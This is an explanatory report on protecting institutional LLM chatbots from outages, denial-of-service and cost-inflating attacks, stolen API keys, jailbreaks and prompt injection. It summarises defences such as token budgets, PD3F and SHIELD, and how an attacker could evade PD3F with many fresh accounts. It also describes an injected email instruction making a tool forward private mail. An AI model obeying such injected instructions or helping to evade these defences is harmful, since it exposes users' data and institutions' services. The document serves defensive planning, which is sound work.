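|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

These figures are not evidence of attacks, because a user who reports that a chatbot has stopped working cannot tell whether the cause is a flood of malicious traffic, a software fault or too many customers. The failure could also be in a login system or an underlying cloud service.

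These counts are also an imperfect measure of reliability. A service's reports can rise because it has gained users, and a service that normally gets few complaints can pass the tenfold threshold more easily than one that gets many. Claude's 39 days may therefore overstate how much less reliable it was than ChatGPT. The counts also don't measure how often GOV.UK Chat was down, because it uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. But an increase from six days to 51 is large enough that an institution should plan for its provider to be unavailable sometimes, whatever the cause.

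When many institutions share a provider, an outage there can cut off service to all of them at once. Suppose ten public offices each have a chatbot that is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, claimants who can't use one chatbot can usually still use the others, and only one office's phone lines get busier. If all ten chatbots fail together because they share a provider, each office has the same total downtime, but all ten get extra calls at once. The problem is worse if the offices have cut call-centre staff because the chatbots were handling half the questions.

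How much a second provider helps as a backup depends on what it shares with the first. A service that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Two such services with independent failures would both be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each one's downtime came from a shared cloud or login system, that overlap would be at least 44 hours. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, similarly argues that businesses inherit the cloud's risks in addition to the AI provider's own.

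The Department of War says that adding Grok to GenAI.mil eliminates "vendor lock". Having several models protects the platform's users if one company's model fails or a government order withdraws it, as happened with Fable 5, but not if the platform itself goes down. More than a million weekly users would then lose all the models at once. GOV.UK Chat's developers showed that a public body can change supplier when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but they did so while developing and testing the chatbot, not during an outage.

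### Do large operators have an advantage?

High volume arguably makes a service safer against denial of service, because a large operator shares its spare capacity among many users and a single attacker takes up a smaller share of it. In the queue illustration, one 40-second request every 200 seconds uses 20% of the server's time. With ten such servers and ten times the traffic, the same attacker would use 2% of the total server time.

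Sharing also shortens ordinary waits. Half of all users have to wait when a single server is busy half the time, but fewer than 4% do when ten servers, each busy half the time, share one queue, according to the standard queueing formula for randomly varying service times. An attacker would need to send far more traffic to produce the same delay.

Large providers can afford security staff who watch for attacks day and night, and they see attacks on many customers. If someone tries a new jailbreak on one hospital's chatbot, the provider can train a classifier to block it for every other hospital it serves. A hospital running its own server would see only attacks on itself.

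These advantages mainly benefit the provider. A benefits office with a million users may have only one account, one rate limit and one budget. If the provider stops serving the office at an agreed limit, the provider's extra capacity doesn't help the office. If there is no limit, the office has to pay for the attacker's requests.

High volume can also make a small attack harder to see. In the false-alarm illustration, random variation alone would move the daily number of false alarms up or down by about 70 on a typical day, so the 95 flags from real attacks could go unnoticed. On a service with 300 requests a day, the same 95 flags would be obvious by midday. A large operator can recover much of this lost sensitivity by counting flags for each account, but an anonymous service may have no accounts.

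The number of users is therefore a poor guide to exposure on its own. GenAI.mil has far more users than GOV.UK Chat, but they are Defense Department personnel, and the department can discipline anyone who attacks the system. A medium-sized hospital that runs a public chatbot on its own single server may be more exposed than either, because people can use it anonymously, the server has little spare capacity, and patients may need an answer that night.

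## Protections an institution can put in place

The medium-sized hospital with a public chatbot on its own server can add protections at several points between a patient's first message and a nurse acting on the answer. Most of these protections help against either jailbreaks or denial of service, but not both, and nearly all inconvenience some honest users.

### Accounts

If patients log in with the account they already use for appointments, the hospital can give each of them a separate usage allowance. This helps against floods of requests and long-answer attacks, but does little against a jailbreak that works at the first attempt. Requiring a login also shuts out people who have no account, and some patients will not want a question about a sexually transmitted infection stored next to their name. Logins fail when attackers steal accounts or invent identities, as GAO's investigators did.

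As a compromise, the hospital could keep anonymous access but limit anonymous visitors' combined use to, say, 30% of the server's capacity. An attacker could still fill that share and lock out other anonymous visitors, but patients who logged in would still have the rest.

### Stolen keys

A hospital that rents its model also has to protect its API key, the string of characters that identifies its software to the provider. The provider bills the hospital for every request sent with the key, so anyone who copies it can use the model at the hospital's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". The chatbot's login, limits and filters don't stop the thief, whose requests go directly to the provider.

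In May 2024, Sysdig, the security company that coined the term "LLMjacking", documented a case in which intruders took cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework. They used the credentials to try to reach Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day in the worst case, in which the intruders use the whole quota. No one is known to have paid such a bill. At that rate, an attack that went unnoticed from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would cost about $120,000.

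Thieves can also sell stolen access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations" that resell access to leading models at a discount, often to developers. The operators could not profit if they paid full price for tokens, so many use stolen credentials. A hospital employee who used such a reseller would be sending prompts through a stranger's computer. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that an untrustworthy intermediary could also alter prompts to make the answers longer and more expensive.

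Hatagale, of the security company SecureLayer7, recommends storing keys in a vault, replacing them regularly, restricting what each can do, capping spending, and watching for usage that does not match the institution's traffic. The last check can be simple. If the chatbot's log shows 4,000 questions and the provider's bill shows 90,000 requests, someone else is probably using the key. These precautions hardly affect patients, although replacing a key carelessly can interrupt the service. A thief who uses the key only a little each day may still go unnoticed.

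### Counting tokens instead of requests

A limit of ten requests a minute treats these two users alike:

| User | Requests a minute | Tokens per answer | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user at the limit | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Attacker at the limit | 10 | 32,768 | 327,680 |

The attacker uses about 109 times as much output as the ordinary user. A budget of 6,000 tokens a minute would limit the attacker's account to twice the ordinary user's consumption, however the attacker divided it among requests. On a server that can generate 60,000 tokens a minute, one such account could use at most a tenth of the capacity. Ten accounts could still use all of it, so the hospital also needs a limit on the combined output of all accounts.

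The length of an answer is unknown when it starts. If the software deducts tokens from an account's budget only when an answer is complete, an attacker can send ten requests at once, and all ten will start while the budget is still full. The software should therefore reserve the maximum length in advance and return any unused tokens afterward. With a budget of 6,000 tokens and a cap of 2,000 per answer, an account could have up to three answers in progress at once, a limit that would rarely affect someone typing questions by hand.

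A budget should also count hidden reasoning and, usually at a lower weight, the text the model reads. Counting input can hurt honest users with large documents. If input counted at full weight, a clinician who uploaded a patient file of 20,000 tokens would exceed a budget of 6,000 before the model wrote anything. The hospital could give clinicians a larger allowance, or let people save unused tokens up to a ceiling. An attacker could save them too, so the ceiling determines the largest burst from one account.

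Token budgets work less well when a third party causes the extra work. If the benefits claimant uploaded a letter containing an OverThink decoy, the extra reasoning could use up her budget. The cap would still save the office money, but she would get no answer.

### Input limits

OWASP recommends checking that inputs stay within a reasonable size. A limit on prompt length prevents very large documents from occupying the server during prefill, and gives attackers less text in which to scatter the parts of a forbidden question. However, patients with long letters must shorten them or upload them in parts.

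Limits on prompt length don't stop ThinkTrap, because its prompts are short. The hospital's software should therefore also restrict the settings that a request can change, such as the maximum answer length and the number of alternative answers. The second of these settings could crash older versions of vLLM.

### Admission control and priority queues

Admission control means deciding whether the server has room for a request before starting it. If the server is nearly full, the software can hold the request briefly or tell the patient at once to phone instead. An immediate refusal is annoying but more useful than a blank screen for two minutes. Admission control protects requests already in progress from a flood of new ones. It fails if the software counts only the memory a request needs at the start, because the KV cache keeps growing. In that case, per-user memory quotas are the better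 protection.

With a priority queue, the hospital could answer nurses' questions about medicines before the public's questions about parking. The priority has to depend on the account or system that sent the request, since anyone can type "urgent". A stolen staff account would still give an attacker the same priority as a nurse. At busy times the public might wait indefinitely, so the software should gradually raise the priority of old requests or reserve some capacity for them.

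### PD3F: lower priority and shorter answers for suspicious users

The Pluggable and Dynamic DoS-Defense Framework, or *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combines scheduling with limits on answer length. It adjusts its treatment of each user according to how that user's earlier requests behaved.

After each request, it compares the running time, processor use and answer length with those of an average legitimate request. The comparison is the ratio

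I = ‖r‖ / ‖r₀‖

where r is the list of three measurements for the request, r₀ is the list for an average legitimate one, and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in r. A second index compares the pattern of running time, memory, prompt length and answer length with the usual pattern. This is meant to separate an attack from a legitimate request that takes a long time because the user supplied a long document.

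Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score. The score rises if both indices are normal, falls slightly if one is abnormal, and falls in proportion to the resources used if both are. The server takes the next requests from the users with the highest scores, and users who have waited a long time regain some of their score.

The second stage sets the point at which the system starts trying to end a user's answer:

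L = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

- S is the user's current score and S₀ is the starting score.
- L_max is the longest answer the server allows.
- L_min is twice the length of an average answer.

With an average answer of 300 tokens and a maximum of 4,096, a user with the starting score could receive 4,096 tokens before the system intervened. A user with half that score could receive 2,348, and one with a score of zero could receive 600. Beyond this point, the software raises the probability of the end token, which Engorgio lowers. The increase is larger if the text is repeating itself.

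Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers alongside ten legitimate users who each sent five requests, on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They capped answers at 4,096 tokens. The published totals imply that 10 of the 60 requests were malicious. The attacks were AutoDoS, an attack with optimised prompts, and one that poisons the model's training data. The table gives requests served per minute for three of the models, calculated from the paper's totals. "In order" means first come, first served.

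| Model | Under attack, in order | Under attack, PD3F | No attack, in order | No attack, PD3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.63 | 1.64 | 7.27 | 8.54 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The figures measured during attacks include malicious requests, and the improvement for legitimate users alone was larger. In most scenarios, PD3F served legitimate users more than four times as fast as a first-come, first-served queue and more than twice as fast as a system in which users took turns.

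When there was no attack, PD3F cut the number of requests served per minute by 40% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the paper concludes that it preserves normal performance. That would be a large loss for a hospital that is rarely attacked. Zhang and colleagues also had the simulated server handle one request at a time to make the defence as effective as possible. On a server with continuous batching, a long answer blocks fewer people, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

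PD3F also raises false alarms, although the paper claims it has none. On the Mistral model, 5% to 7% of the requests it flagged were legitimate. That share would be higher at a hospital where attacks are rarer than in the paper's tests. Users flagged by mistake would at least get slower service and shorter answers instead of a ban.

An attacker who understood PD3F could exploit its reliance on past behaviour. The system can calculate the indices only after a request has finished, and a new user begins with a full score. Someone with many new accounts could therefore use each to send one compute-heavy request. Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F against existing attacks, not attacks redesigned to get around it.

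### Defences that learn from missed attacks

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the defence to deal with changing attacks. Its filter first compares a prompt's meaning with that of known attacks, then searches the prompt for exact pieces of them, and finally uses a language model to assess whether the prompt is meant to exhaust resources. If an attack gets through and causes excessive output, other programs find the part responsible, add it to the collection of known attacks and, if the attack is of a new type, rewrite the instructions for the filter's language model.

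The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Attack | Filter for improbable wording | Language model alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Optimised prompts (GCG-DoS) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's main advantage is on AutoDoS, whose prompts are fluent. On EOGen, the much simpler filter for improbable wording did slightly better.

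The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. According to the paper, catching an attack early avoids the slow final stage, but a harmless request has to pass all three. If the stages run one after another, every honest user waits about 1.8 seconds before the main model starts. A hospital might accept that delay for a long document but not for every short question.

SHIELD also can't learn from a new kind of attack until it has missed one. Sivaroopan and colleagues tested four published attacks, and they say that defending such systems against attackers who adapt is still an open problem. Their results are therefore good evidence that SHIELD recognises familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who keeps rewriting prompts until one passes.

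Attackers have found new ways to lengthen answers. Miao and colleagues add text to a question that makes the model begin with a short phrase of doubt and keep reconsidering its answer. On a set of school maths problems, this lengthened responses up to 31.5-fold with access to the model's parameters and up to 18.5-fold without it. They report that the attack also withstood several mitigation strategies. A filter for malicious prompts is therefore a poor substitute for a token budget, which limits the length of an answer even if nobody recognises the prompt as an attack.

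Adaptive limits on reasoning and tool access are less mature than fixed ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) still lists them as a subject for research. A fixed budget will sometimes cut off a legitimate task, but the institution can predict when.

### Monitoring across sessions

A person who tries a jailbreak in 20 separate chats may look harmless in each one. A hospital can spot the repetition by counting each account's blocked messages across all its chats.

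Suppose 100,000 patients each send 20 harmless messages a month and the safety classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages. If one flag triggered a review, staff would review about 9,500 innocent patients each month. If a review required three flags, the number would fall to about 13, assuming the errors were independent. Someone who sent 100 variations of a forbidden request would still receive about ten flags on average, even if the classifier recognised only one variation in ten.

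False alarms are not fully independent. A nurse on a poisons ward, for example, may trigger the same one every day, so the hospital should have someone look at the account before suspending it. Monitoring also requires keeping records of what people ask, and attackers can avoid it by spreading their attempts over many accounts.

Staff can monitor computing use in the same way. Wang and colleagues consider monitoring how often users generate text to be the most practical defence against attacks like Fill and Squeeze. Retraining a very large model to resist such attacks would be prohibitively expensive. Monitoring needs no change to the model, but a threshold low enough to catch an attacker who works slowly could also flag a ward where several nurses share one login.

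### What the model is allowed to do

Some jailbreaks and prompt injections will get through. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of language-model risks, says security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes be fooled, with enforceable controls on what the AI can access and do (OWASP, 2026).

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the new list, gives the example of a tool that summarises emails. If the tool can only read messages, an instruction hidden in one of them may spoil the summary, but if it can also send messages, the instruction could make it forward private mail to a stranger. Removing the tool's ability to send makes it somewhat less convenient but prevents an attacker from using it to forward mail.

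The tool should also run with the permissions of the person asking. A patient's chatbot session could then open only that patient's record, even if the patient persuaded the model to request someone else's. This fails when the person's own access is too broad. If every doctor can open every record, an instruction injected into any doctor's session can make the tool open any record.

Agents also need a "circuit breaker" that stops a task after a set number of steps or tool calls. It ends loops such as those caused by a malicious verification tool, but it may also stop a legitimate search through hundreds of files that is nearly done. The agent should save its work when it is stopped so that the user can decide whether to continue.

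### Human approval

When an action could do serious harm, the software can prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. Citadelo lists sending, deleting, paying and changing permissions as examples. Who should approve depends on the attack. Showing the user the exact email before it goes out may be enough against a prompt injection, because the user is honest. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and would approve the action, so somebody else has to check it.

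The approver needs to see the original information as well as the model's account of it. A doctor would be much more likely to notice the tripled dose of OxyContin in Doctronic's note if the screen showed the normal dose beside it.

Approval adds delay and takes staff time, and approvers can become as careless as people who review thousands of false alarms. A hospital should therefore require approval only for a small number of consequential actions, not for routine ones such as giving out visiting hours.

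### Spending caps

A hard cap stops spending at a set limit, whereas an alert only notifies the institution that spending is high. A cap limits losses from denial-of-wallet attacks and stolen keys, but it also lets an attacker shut down the service by using up the budget. The period the cap covers therefore matters, because the service can stay down until the next period begins.

Suppose a benefits office normally spends $100 a day on its chatbot. With a monthly cap of $3,000, a large attack on the first night could use up the budget and leave claimants without the chatbot for the rest of the month. With a daily cap of $200, the service would return the next morning. An attack like ThinkTrap that added $260 a day would bring spending to $360 a day and reach the daily cap after about 13 hours, assuming steady traffic.

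When spending reaches the cap, the office could keep answering users who log in, or switch to short answers from official guidance, rather than close completely. It could also set separate caps for the public chatbot and for staff, so that an attack on one would not close the other. Caps can fail if the provider reports usage late, because spending continues in the meantime, so the office's own software should count tokens as it sends and receives them.

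### A second model and a manual procedure

A second model can keep a service running when the first provider has an outage or withdraws its model. The institution has to prepare the second model in advance, with its own tested prompts and safeguards, and repeat those tests whenever either model changes. Users may notice differences in the answers. If the second model is easier to jailbreak, an attacker may try to force a switch to it.

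Switching to the backup also sends it the attacker's requests. If long answers have filled the first server, the same requests could soon fill the second. The token budgets and admission control should therefore sit in front of both models, and the software should drop suspicious unfinished requests instead of forwarding them.

Staff use the manual procedure when no model is available or nobody trusts the answers. For nurses, it could be a printed dilution table and a pharmacist's phone number. If the chatbot handles 300 questions a day and a pharmacist needs four minutes for each, replacing it would take 20 hours of work a day. Few hospitals can spare that much of their pharmacists' time, so the procedure should state which questions pharmacists will answer first.

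Staff also need practice working without the chatbot. A hospital that has relied on its chatbot for two years may find that the printed table is out of date and that new nurses have never used it. Switching the chatbot off for an hour on a quiet day would reveal such problems at little risk, provided the pharmacist knew about it.

### Guidance and legal duties

OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption contains 15 recommendations, including limits on input size and requests, timeouts, limits on queued actions, logging, and graceful degradation, which keeps part of a service running under heavy load. Its advice on rate limits counts only requests. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the new edition says this is no longer enough and adds token-aware cost controls, spending caps and circuit breakers for agents. The change is sensible, because even ten requests a minute can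 use a lot of computing power if the answers are long.

NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy is also voluntary and more useful for classifying risks than as a checklist. It treats disrupting a service as a separate goal from manipulating its output, stealing private information or misusing a model. For prompt injection, it suggests designing systems on the assumption that attacks may succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions.

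Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but only for high-risk systems. Robustness measures may include backup or fail-safe plans, and security measures must address, where appropriate, poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no token limit or maximum downtime. The system's "provider" is mainly responsible for meeting these requirements, and the provider can be an institution that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name.

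A chatbot that explains benefit rules would probably fall outside Article 15, while a system that assesses eligibility for benefits would generally be high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as benefit eligibility and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. Institutions that buy such systems now will probably still be using them on those dates, so they have reason to put these requirements into the contract.

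### Measures for each arrangement

| Measure | Staff using a commercial chatbot | Public service on a provider's API | Model on the institution's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys | Staff logins; close accounts when people leave | User logins or a shared anonymous pool; keys in a vault | User logins; keep the model server off the public internet |
| Token budgets and input limits | Choose a plan with suitable limits | Set both in the institution's software | Set both in front of the server |
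| Admission control and priority | Provider's responsibility | Reserve part of the provider's allowance for urgent uses | Essential, with memory quotas |
| Monitoring across sessions | Use the provider's administration tools | Compare the institution's logs with the provider's bill | Monitor accounts, memory and waiting times |
| Tool permissions and human approval | Switch off unneeded connections to email and files | Enforce in the institution's software | Enforce in the institution's software |
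| Spending caps | Mainly for plans that charge extra for heavy use | Essential, preferably daily | Mainly for rented or automatically added servers |
| Second model | An approved alternative chatbot | A tested model from another provider, preferably on another cloud | A second server or a rented model that may lawfully receive the data |
| Manual procedure | Staff do the task without AI | Phone line and published guidance | Printed instructions and a person on call |
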